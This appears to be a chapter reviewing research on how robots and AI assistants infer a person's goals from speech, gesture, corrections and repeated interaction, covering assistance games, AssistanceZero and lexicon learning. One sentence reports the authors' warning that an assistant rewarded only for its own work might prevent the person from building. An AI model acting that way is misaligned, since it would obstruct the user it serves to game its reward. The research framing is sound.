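Gonzalez and colleagues watched 12 people try to communicate with a robotic wall whose three columns could bend to form shelves. Participants had to place coloured blocks at heights shown on a card, so they needed the wall to form and adjust shelves. An experimenter controlled the wall remotely, but participants thought it could see, hear and feel them. In the first and last of four stages, they could signal however they liked. In the two middle stages, they could use only their voice or only their hands.

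By the last stage, eight of the 12 participants were mixing speech with gesture or touch. They gave some signals at the same time, such as saying "make a shelf here" while touching a spot. They gave others in sequence, such as pointing at a shelf, saying "move down", then tapping it twice to make it go away. Four of the eight had used only their hands at the start. These four may have added speech because they came to prefer it, or because the voice-only stage had just given them practice.

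In the voice-only stage, participants didn't say which column they meant in 38 per cent of requests for a new shelf and 70 per cent of requests for an adjustment. The experimenter had to infer the column from the person's gaze, posture and previous request. Gestures alone were no clearer. People held out an arm with the palm facing the wall to mean four different things: stop moving, put that empty shelf away, make a shelf here, or raise the shelf to my hand.

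Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat each signal as further evidence about what the person intends, rather than have a fixed response to each gesture. If no shelf is moving, for example, an outstretched palm is unlikely to mean "stop".

A small study is better at showing that something happens than at showing how common it is. One session is enough to show that a palm can mean several things. But even if the 12 participants were a random sample, the eight who preferred to mix channels would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 35 to 90 per cent among people in general. And because a person interpreted the messages, the study shows what a robot would have to understand but doesn't test whether one could.

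### Signals that conflict

Suppose the person says "small" while pointing at a large mug that has a small one beside it. If the gesture gives the large mug a probability of 0.95 and the small one 0.05, and the word has the same likelihoods as before, the robot assigns 0.51 to the large mug and 0.49 to the small one. This near tie at least makes the conflict between the word and the gesture obvious.

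A conflict between the point and the word is easier to miss when the point is more precise. Suppose the point gives the large mug a probability of 0.99. After hearing "small", the robot still gives it 0.85, which might seem high enough to act on. But given where she was pointing, the robot had only about a 6 per cent chance of hearing "small". Scaling the products to add up to 1 hides this, so the robot needs to check how surprising the signals were before it scales them. A surprising combination might mean that a small mug is hidden from its camera behind the large one.

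Designers can also decide in advance which channel takes priority. *Just Like This* gives an explicit spoken value priority over a size or speed estimated from the hands. If a person says "ten centimetres" while holding her hands 12 centimetres apart, the robot should usually use the spoken value. But this rule fails if speech recognition mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", because the robot then ignores the gesture that could have revealed the error.

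Multiplying the evidence doesn't work for corrections. If she says "the left one – no, the right one", a robot that does this gives both phrases equal weight and ends up undecided, although she meant the second to replace the first. It also doesn't work for "no, wrong", which one of the people at the robotic wall said after a mistake, because that is a comment on the robot's last action.

A robot should also avoid ruling out a goal completely because of one signal. If it gave "small" a likelihood of zero for large mugs, no later evidence could make a large mug a possible goal again. Koley and colleagues avoid this by keeping a minimum number of candidates for every goal. In simulated trials, their robot needed 1.88 signals on average when it started with 40 per cent of its candidates on the goal farthest from the right one, compared with 1.75 when it started with no favourite.

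### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds from each signal makes a robot overconfident if the signals aren't independent. Suppose the robot tracks the person's arm and her gaze, and each favours one mug over another by 3 to 1. If they are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. But if she always looks where she points, her gaze adds nothing once the robot has seen the arm, and the correct probability is 75 per cent.

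A single signal can cause the same error if the robot records it many times. Suppose a camera logs the blimp's position 100 times a second for five seconds after a push. If each of the 500 readings favoured one goal by 1.01 to 1, treating them as independent would produce odds of about 145 to 1 from one push. Koley and colleagues avoid this by giving every push a fixed total weight, divided among its readings. More frequent readings then describe the push more precisely without giving it more weight.

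A helpful sender also chooses her words and gestures together. The earlier shelf held a small blue mug, a large blue one and a large white one. A pragmatic robot that hears only "blue" leans towards the large blue mug, because she would probably have said "small" if she meant the small one. But if she is also pointing at the small blue mug, she may have left out "small" because the point made it unnecessary. Suppose the point alone gives the three mugs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Reading "blue" literally raises the small blue mug to 0.78, while reading the word pragmatically but in isolation leaves it at 0.70. To reason correctly about her choice, the robot has to compare the whole message with other whole messages, such as the same point with a different word.

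The robot's own behaviour can also mislead it about the person's goal. The plans that CLIPS considers include the assistant's actions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that those actions shouldn't count as evidence of the goal, because an assistant that hasn't moved yet could conclude that the person needs no help.

Suppose the robot would stand still on 10 per cent of turns if the person's plan needed its help, and on 90 per cent if it didn't. If the robot started from even odds, waited two turns because it was unsure, and counted that waiting as evidence, it would become 99 per cent sure that she didn't need its help. CLIPS therefore uses the robot's actions to work out how the world has changed, but uses only the person's words and actions as evidence of her plan.

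### Bad timing

A system that combines several channels has to match signals from the same moment. Speech recognition and interpretation take time, and in *Just Like This* the interpretation step alone took a median of four seconds. By then a pointing hand might be back on the desk, so the system records when the speech took place and looks for gestures from 1.5 seconds before it began to 1 second after it ended.

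The length of that window is a compromise. For a two-second sentence, the system considers 4.5 seconds of hand movement, which may include reaching for a cup. A shorter window would exclude more accidental movements but would miss people who point well before they speak. The system also keeps gestures in order, because "put this there" involves two pointing gestures, and swapping them would make the robot carry the wrong thing.

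The meaning of a command can also depend on when it is spoken. "Go left" means left of the blimp's heading at the moment the person speaks, so Koley and colleagues store the blimp's position and heading with each command. If the blimp were turning at 45 degrees a second and the command took one second to process, using the later heading would send it 45 degrees off course. With eight goals evenly spaced around it, the blimp would head for the goal next to the intended one.

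## Learning a goal by asking and working together

A robot working alongside the person doesn't have to get the whole goal from her first message. It can bring a mug and see whether she takes it, ask which one she meant, or stop when she says "no". She can say less at the start because she can correct the robot's mistakes later.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of collaboration a formal model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The model has these parts:

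| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | $s$ | Where each mug is, and where the two agents are |
| Person's actions | $a^H$ | Reaching, speaking, taking a mug, putting it back |
| Robot's actions | $a^R$ | Fetching a mug, waiting, asking |
| Rule for how the state changes | $T$ | A mug that the robot lifts leaves the shelf |
| Hidden goal | $\theta$ | The person's weights for blue, small and chipped |
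| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | How much she values what just happened |
| Robot's belief | $b(\theta)$ | The probability it gives to each set of weights |

At each step, both agents see the state, act, and see what the other did. They try to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

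Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the two agents' policies, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the goals it observed would watch a woman make her morning coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for her to have coffee. Second, the ordinary method assumes that she makes the coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching. It doesn't allow for her to explain the steps, or for the robot to ask what a button does and try the machine under her guidance.

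They prove that the robot can act optimally from the current state and its belief alone. Once it has used "not that one" to update its belief, it doesn't need to remember the remark. The problem therefore reduces to a decision problem for a single planner who can't see everything, which is much smaller than most problems in which two agents hold different information. It has one hidden state for each pairing of a world state and a goal, so a kitchen with 1,000 arrangements and 125 reward functions would have 125,000 such states.

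Planning is still hard because the robot has to consider how each action the person might take next would change its belief. The solution also describes the best the two could do if they had agreed on their policies before the person learned the goal. People and robots seldom have such an agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a pair would reach one.

### Why the sender may teach

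Because the reward is shared, the person gains when the robot learns, so it can be worth doing her own part slightly worse to help it learn. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. She goes first and makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

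| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would then conclude that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less to her directly, but it gains her 4.1 from the robot's work. One of each is her best choice whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would choose it only at exactly 0.5. The robot in this example assumes that she is ignoring it, so teaching can help even when the receiver doesn't expect to be taught.

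They also compared the two kinds of sender in simulation, using 500 random reward functions on a grid. In one illustration, a sender who acted as if alone went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other areas. A sender who took the robot's learning into account visited both valuable areas. Across the simulations, robots that learned from the second kind of sender lost less reward when they later acted alone.

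Simulated senders can work out the best lesson exactly, but people may not be able to. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of robots that learn from people, suggests that in complicated tasks people may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than to teach optimally. A teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

### When to ask

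The robot can also take the initiative by asking a question. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting mug A and 0.3 to mug B. The right mug is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. If it fetches A immediately, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it asks first and her answer is fully reliable, it will always bring the right mug and earn 1, less the cost $c$ of interrupting her. Asking therefore pays as long as $c$ is below 0.6. In general, when the robot gives its favourite a probability of $p$, asking pays if

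$$c < 2(1 - p)$$

The limit changes if the answer is unreliable or a mistake is more serious:

| Situation | Best result without asking | Result after asking, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.7, reliable answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Belief 0.9, reliable answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Belief 0.7, answer right 90% of the time | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Belief 0.7, answer right 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
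| Belief 0.7, reliable answer, wrong mug costs 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An answer that is right only 70 per cent of the time is worthless here, because the robot's own guess is just as good. In the last row, fetching A would earn −0.8 on average, so the robot does better to fetch nothing and earn 0. The value of the question in that row is therefore its average gain over fetching nothing.

The robot could also start reaching for mug A and watch for an objection. If she always stops a wrong reach in time, and correcting it reduces the reward by 0.5, the average reward is 0.85. This is better than asking if a question reduces the reward by more than 0.15. But if she notices only 80 per cent of wrong reaches, the average falls to 0.76, and the robot should ask if a question reduces the reward by less than 0.24. Reaching first works best when mistakes are easy to see and undo, so the robot should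 ask before putting a hand-painted mug in the dishwasher.

None of this helps when the robot isn't in doubt. If it assigns a probability of 1 to "any mug on this shelf is fine to use", it will calculate that asking about the guest's mug has no value. This may be part of why the computer agents that Huang and colleagues tested seldom asked about missing limits.

### A game with $10^{400}$ possible goals

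Earlier work had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tackled one with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The pair gains a point for each block either of them places or removes correctly, and loses one for each mistake. The assistant can move, build and break blocks but can't talk, so it has to infer the plan from what the person does.

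The assistant can give some kinds of help with little knowledge of the plan. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding decorations requires much more specific information. The plans came from houses people had designed for an earlier project, and the researchers tested the assistant on houses it hadn't seen in training.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the plan were wrong and lost points. Its score also depended on what a simulated person did, so PPO couldn't easily learn which of its own actions had helped. The best variant, which received points only for its own blocks, built just 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building and doing the work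 itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, how many points the pair can still expect, and which actions look promising. A search procedure uses these estimates to simulate sequences of actions by both players and find those that do well on average over the plans that remain possible. The network then learns from the results, as in AlphaZero, the chess and Go program that this method extends.

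With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It needed its memory to do this, as a version whose network couldn't carry information from one step to the next made about as many mistakes as correct additions.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used a more realistic simulated person to compare their assistant with two that learned mainly by imitation. The pretrained one learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated building sessions, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The fine-tuned one was then trained further on recordings of a human expert helping people build.

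| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study that followed, sixteen people each did a practice round and then built the same house four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human.

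Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. The assistant presumably learned from other houses that walls tend to be level, so it could infer from one broken block that the whole row was too high.

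The study shows that a person's actions alone can convey much of a complicated goal during the work. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because that method is hard to apply to this game. Rating a single step to the left, for instance, makes little sense without knowing what the assistant will do next.

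### What theory guarantees

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its policy is close to the best one. Two theoretical papers from 2026 offer guarantees, but each relies on assumptions that would be hard to satisfy in a kitchen.

Lazarski and Fisac's proof requires every goal to have its own free signal, and they also give a procedure that checks whether a game meets this condition. If it does, the procedure returns an optimal pair of policies. The work grows only with the number of goals multiplied by both agents' numbers of actions. For 125 goals and eight actions per agent, that is 8,000 combinations, a trivial number for a computer. If the check fails, the procedure reports the failure and returns no policy.

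The robot imagines three agents in turn: a person who just does the task, a literal robot that watches her, and a person who teaches that literal robot. It then interprets the real person as if she were this teacher. In the four-block example, this works only because the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did and started with a 0.2 belief in the wide shape, the person would get the tall shape whichever placement she chose. She would then have no reason to prefer either placement, and the real robot would learn nothing from her choice.

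The size of the effect depends on how often the imagined robot slips. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A person who wants the wide shape gains 0.92 points on average by putting her block at the side if the imagined robot's reliability is 1, on the same scale as the person's $\beta$, but only 0.0025 if it is 10. With a reliability of 10 and a person whose $\beta$ is 5, the real robot's belief in the wide shape stays at 0.20 after she puts her block at the side, instead of rising to 0.71. This problem doesn't arise in the proof because it assumes a perfectly rational person, who would act on even the tiniest advantage.

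*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that every goal has its own signal. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and neither starts with a good policy. In each round, the person sees her current preference, which can change between rounds, and acts. The assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

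The number of possible plans makes this difficult. A plan specifies what she does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each of her actions. With eight preferences, four actions and eight responses, there are already $4^8 \times 8^4$ plans, or about 268 million. The paper gives learning methods that run in a reasonable time and eventually earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed plan would have earned.

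It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 63 per cent is a worst-case guarantee, and the share may be much higher in a particular game.

The pair approaches that level faster if both start with a shared code, a table that turns sequences of her actions into assistant policies. Without one, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. With the shared table, halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

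These guarantees hold only if the person follows a particular algorithm that plans for both agents, carries out her half of the plan and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to catch up. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods, but it has to find out the reward after every round, as if she scored each delivery. Her preferences may change, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantees would not cover someone who stopped liking blue mugs because the robot kept bringing them.

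### Learning from reactions

People rarely give scores, but they do react. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* studied what a learner can get from such reactions when people phrase them however they like. One person steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. Another, who could see the values, commented after each of ten rounds. The comments took three main forms, shown here with kitchen examples:

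| Kind of comment | Example | What the robot applies it to | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Good job" | Everything it just did | 63% |
| Descriptive | "Chipped mugs are bad" | The feature named | 34% |
| Imperative | "You should have brought the white one" | The features of that option | 6% |

Some rounds contained more than one kind. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

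The computer models measured how positive each comment was and treated that as evidence about the weights:

$$\text{sentiment} \approx f^{\top} w$$

As before, $w$ is the list of weights, and $f$ records which features the comment is about. If the robot brings a small blue chipped mug and hears "no", it lowers its estimates for all three features. If it then brings a small blue whole mug and hears "perfect", it raises its estimates for small and blue again, while its estimate for chipped stays low. If the person had first said "I don't want chipped ones", the robot wouldn't have needed the second trip to learn this.

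The best model added the assumptions that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is praise and that features nobody mentions are unimportant.

A person can also react while the agent is still acting. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), a person and a computer agent collected matching cards in a 3D game. The person typed instructions and could press a "good" or "bad" button at any moment while the agent carried them out.

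The main difficulty was working out which action a button press referred to. Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds for human reaction time and assigned the press to whatever the agent was doing then. If the agent starts to turn, steps forward a second later, and the person presses "bad" 0.1 seconds after that, the press counts against the turn. People also wait to see where the agent is heading before they react, so Suhr and Artzi gave actions without feedback the rating of the next rated action, up to eight steps later. This raised the share of rated actions from 63 to 82 per cent and left the share of wrong ratings at about 7 per cent.

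The agent started with 8,790 instructions from games between people. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Because people also adapt to an agent, Suhr and Artzi retested the first and last versions and found that this adaptation didn't explain the whole gain. The agent learned only between rounds, so a "bad" from one player improved the next version for everybody but didn't help the current version learn what that player wanted.

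Senders can also learn from reactions. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), a computer gave the instructions in the same game and learned from how people carried them out. If a person goes to the wrong card, that is evidence that the wording was poor, although nobody has told the system what it should have said.

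DeepMind worked on richer interactions in a virtual environment, with agents that could see, move and talk. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used a second learned agent in place of the human partner for part of the training. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reported an agent that learned mainly by imitating recorded interactions between people. It succeeded in 75 per cent of its interactions with people who weren't trying to trip it up. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then used people's judgements of the agents' behaviour to improve them.

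More recent systems, including AssistanceZero and the robotic airship that learned from pushes and words, revise their estimate of the goal during the task.

### If the robot misunderstands people

All these methods need a model of how a person's goal leads to what she says and does. If that model is wrong, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion even from a clear reaction.

A robot can easily misread silence. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that the person wants mug A, reaches for A and hears no objection. If it assumes that she would object to every wrong reach, it becomes certain that she wants A. If she notices only half of wrong reaches, it should be 82 per cent sure, and a reliable answer would still be worth 0.35. Because the robot is certain, it sees no value in asking and doesn't ask the question that could have exposed its error.

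Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much the model matters by training assistants with eight different simulated people. They compared the simulated people with real ones, and four of the eight show the pattern:

| Simulated person | House built alone after 10 minutes | Error in predicting real people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from rewards | 99% | 12.23 |
| Learned from rewards, with search | 100% | 6.85 |
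| Imitates recordings | 41% | 1.89 |
| Imitates recordings and plans ahead | 75% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 80% | – |

The simulated people who had learned only from rewards built faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly. When the researchers tested every assistant with every simulated person, the assistants trained with these reward-only simulated people did worst. The assistants trained with simulated people who both imitated recordings and planned ahead did best, and the human study used one of these assistants.

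The objection is right about models that assume people act efficiently, but a model doesn't have to be perfect to help. The model used in the human study came from 18 recorded sessions with only five people, and the assistant built on it still reduced the average number of actions for most of a new group of 16. Minecraft may be a favourable case because the participants had a fixed plan in front of them and no reason to change their minds, whereas a person in a kitchen may not know which mug she wants until she sees it.

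In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot lost the least reward when it expected the person to be fairly reliable but to make some mistakes. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching her. One that expected perfection also did worse, because many different goals lead to the same perfect path.

A robot can also detect when its model has stopped working. Lazarski and Fisac's analysis excludes actions that make no sense under any goal, such as placing a block far away from the others. They say that a robot that saw such an action would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. In the kitchen, that would be a good time for the robot to ask about the goal.

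### Could text teach the same things?

A robot might instead learn what people want by reading about it or by studying recordings of other people's conversations. It would then interrupt the person much less, but the experiments only partly show how much it would lose by not asking.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* provides the closest comparison. Each of its three models learned once from live teachers, who responded to what that model had just done, and once from replayed comments that teachers had made to human learners. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible, averaged over ten rounds.

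| Model | Replayed comments | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |

Human learners scored 44.3, but they also saw their own scores, which the models didn't. All three models scored higher with live teachers than with replayed messages. The difference wasn't significant across all rounds, but it grew significantly as the rounds went on. This would be expected if live teachers help by responding to the learner's actual mistakes, since a replayed message such as "nice, but avoid the yellow ones" is little use to a learner that already avoids them.

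Recorded comments worked better when they were more varied. In a separate test, the researchers drew each comment at random from all the teachers' comments, and the pragmatic model scored 52.5. The test used a different set of levels, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the 42.8 for live teaching, but it still suggests that a varied collection can make up for some of what a single live teacher provides.

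Other results are mixed on whether live interaction teaches an agent more than recorded examples do. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* found that interactive training and some extra learning objectives together improved agents beyond what they learned from copying recorded actions, but the summary result doesn't separate the effects of the two. Suhr and Artzi found that feedback from button presses taught their agent about as much as demonstrations did. On that evidence, live feedback isn't inherently more informative than recorded examples, but it is easier to collect once people are using the system, and it targets the agent's current mistakes.

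None of these experiments tests a current large language model that has read a vast amount of text but can't ask the person anything. Such a model would probably start with a much better guess about mugs. By the earlier formula, raising the robot's initial belief in the right mug from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the maximum value of a question from 0.6 to 0.2. Reading can therefore replace many questions about what people usually want, but not questions about things only someone in this household could know, such as which mug belongs to a guest.

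If the person writes all the instructions in advance, she has to guess what the robot doesn't know. Suppose a task has 20 details and the robot would get 18 of them right without being told. She would still have to write out all 20 to be safe. If the robot can tell which two it is unsure about, it only needs to ask two questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose combining the two sources by training language models in an assistance game whose actions are chat messages. One model would play a user with a task the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that answered too soon would lose reward, so it would have a reason to ask questions first. In a programming version, the goal would be to pass a set of tests. Some tests would be hidden from the user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the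 user hadn't noticed. They outline this as future work and report no results for it.

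## Building shared shorthand over repeated tasks

A person can say less each time to a robot that remembers what she has already explained. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a bed-ridden patient who at first describes a medicine by what it treats and what its bottle looks like. After a week, the patient just asks the nurse for "back meds". This phrase is a convention, a signal whose meaning two agents have settled through repeated use. The convention works only if the receiver updates its lexicon, the map from signals to meanings.

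### Updating the lexicon after each attempt

Suppose the person regularly wants one of three trays, for coffee, tea or a guest, and starts calling them "the usual", "the works" and "the short one". The robot knows that each name stands for a different tray, but not which. Three names can match three trays in six ways, so it starts with six equally likely lexicons. It assumes she wants each tray equally often, uses the right name 90 per cent of the time and each wrong name 5 per cent of the time. She asks for "the works", and the robot guesses she means the tea tray.

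| What happens next | "The works" means coffee | "The works" means tea | "The works" means guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| She accepts the tea tray | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| She sends it back without explaining | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| She sends it back and takes the coffee tray | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robot learns as much from a failure as from a success if it finds out what she wanted instead. If it doesn't, it still has to guess between two trays next time. A success also helps it interpret names she hasn't used yet. Once she has accepted the tea tray after using a different name, the probability that "the usual" means tea falls from 0.33 to 0.05.

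### From blocks to towers

In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people develop shorthand while building things together. In their online study, an instructor saw a scene with two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and typed messages to a builder, who placed the blocks but couldn't write back. The scenes showed the same three towers in different pairs, and each instructor and builder went through the full set of pairs four times over 12 trials.

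| Average per trial | First repetition | Fourth repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| References to blocks | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| References to whole towers | 0.6 | 1.1 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when blocks are missing or extra. A score of 0.88 is roughly one misplaced block out of eight. The researchers recruited 73 pairs but excluded 24 for low accuracy, confusion or poor English, which left 49 pairs (98 people). The scores therefore describe pairs who coped fairly well with the task, and the study can't show how shorthand develops between partners who keep misunderstanding each other.

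Early on, instructors seem to have often named a tower and also described its blocks, which let the builder learn what the name meant. In the first repetition, they mentioned an average of 7.3 blocks, although the towers they hadn't named contained an average of only 5.6. By the fourth repetition, they named an average of 1.1 of the two towers, which left 0.9 of a tower, or 3.6 blocks, to describe piece by piece, and they mentioned exactly 3.6 blocks.

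One instructor began with "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and ended with "upside down U". Others settled on "long C" or "long L". Vocabularies also grew less alike from pair to pair over the four repetitions, so a builder who changed partners late in the study might have had to learn new names for familiar towers.

### Sharing the work between speech and gesture

In their second study, Maeda and colleagues put 20 pairs in separate rooms with augmented-reality headsets. The instructor saw a virtual tower of three LEGO blocks and recorded spoken instructions with hand movements. The builder heard the recording, saw the instructor's hands overlaid on the table, and built the tower from real blocks. The instructor then received a photo of the result. There were again three towers and four repetitions, but the position and orientation of each tower changed every time.

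The success rate rose from 74 to 98 per cent, and instructors used about 25 fewer words per trial with each repetition. In the first repetition, they usually described the blocks and gave the tower a name near the end. In later repetitions, they used the name early. At first, 19 of the 20 builders placed the blocks on the grid one at a time, but by the end 11 put the whole tower together before placing it.

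Speech and gesture could give the same information, or a gesture could complete vague words such as "here" or "like this". When instructors described single blocks in the first repetition, their speech and gestures gave the same information more than 80 per cent of the time. This became less common later, as some instructors replaced more precise words with gestures. For whole towers, the overlap increased. In the first repetition, instructors gave the tower's position in both speech and gesture for only 26 per cent of the time they spent on tower names. This share was 45 points higher in the fourth repetition.

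Maeda and colleagues suggest that instructors used both channels to emphasise what had changed since last time. A tower's shape stayed the same, so a name was enough, but its position was new in every trial. Of these shifts, only the increase for tower position was statistically significant, so the evidence for the general pattern is weaker. In the kitchen, the person might say "the usual, but over *there*" and point to the balcony.

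Instructors also came to rely on different channels. When describing where blocks went, eight of the 20 moved towards vague words with gestures, while four moved towards words alone. A robot that learned only from the average instructor would suit neither group.

### A model with two costs

To explain these patterns, Maeda and colleagues extended the Rational Speech Acts model to messages that combine words and gestures. The sender still weighs informing a literal receiver against effort, but speech and gesture now have separate costs:

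$$U = \beta_i \sum_s \ln P(t_s \mid u_s, h_s) - \beta_u \sum_s C_u(u_s) - \beta_h \sum_s C_h(h_s)$$

Here $t_s$ is the building step the sender has in mind, $u_s$ is what she says and $h_s$ is her gesture. $C_u$ and $C_h$ are the effort that the words and the gesture take, and the three $\beta$s set how much she cares about informing the receiver and about each kind of effort.

In the original model, a signal is either true or false of a thing, so adding a gesture to clear words would provide no information. The extended model allows signals to be unreliable. With the values fitted to the first repetition, words get a weight of 0.87 for a place they describe correctly and 0.13 for any other place, while a gesture gets 0.62 and 0.38. If there are nine possible places, clear words alone give the right one a probability of 0.46, and adding a gesture raises this to 0.58. Whether the gesture is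 worth making depends on how much effort it takes.

The receiver has to work out which name goes with which group of blocks. There are five groups, three whole towers and two parts of towers, so it starts with 120 equally likely lexicons and updates their probabilities after each agreement. It doesn't update them after a failure, although the tray example shows that a failure can be informative. The number of lexicons also grows quickly, to more than 3.6 million with ten groups.

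In one set of simulations, the agents' instructions became shorter over the four repetitions, as people's instructions had. The agents needed six symbols to describe a tower block by block, but two once they had a name for it. In another set, the model reproduced the split between instructors who came to prefer words and those who came to prefer gestures.

| Instructors | Weight on the cost of speech | Weight on the cost of gesture |
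|---|---|---|
| First repetition | 20.25 | 9.23 |
| Fourth repetition, moved towards words alone | 6.17 | 10.15 |
| Fourth repetition, moved towards gestures | 21.01 | 3.09 |

The researchers chose these weights to match the instructors' behaviour, so the close match shows only that changes in them could explain the split. Tired arms would have the same effect on the model as growing confidence in words. The model also starts with a list of possible groups of blocks, so it doesn't explain how people come to see three blocks as one thing.

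### Learning one user's private language

A receiver can learn a user's language from scratch. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) built a block game called SHRDLURN, in which the player sees a target arrangement but can only type commands. The computer can add and remove blocks but starts with no vocabulary. It responds to each command with a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolls down to the right one. This choice gives the computer the correct answer even when its first guess was wrong, and it updates its lexicon immediately.

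The computer links individual words and short phrases to parts of actions, so it can reuse what it learned about "remove" in later commands. But these links can also mislead it. In the paper's example, the computer has learned "remove red" and then sees "remove cyan" for the first time. If it interprets the command literally, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to removing red blocks and 0.2 to removing cyan ones, because "remove" appeared with red blocks before. If it interprets the command pragmatically, it takes into account that a player who wanted to remove the red blocks would probably have said "remove red" again, and it assigns 0.38 to cyan and 0.24 to red.

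One hundred people played the game and typed more than 10,000 commands. The computer started from scratch with each person. The table shows how often its first guess was right, including all its early mistakes.

| How the computer learned | Ten most successful players | All players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised whole commands | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Linked words to parts of actions | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Same, with pragmatic reasoning | 52.8% | 33.8% |

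Pragmatic reasoning helped with players who used words consistently, but it did not help with less consistent players and sometimes hurt performance. The averages for all players include 22 who gave up on teaching and finished mostly by scrolling.

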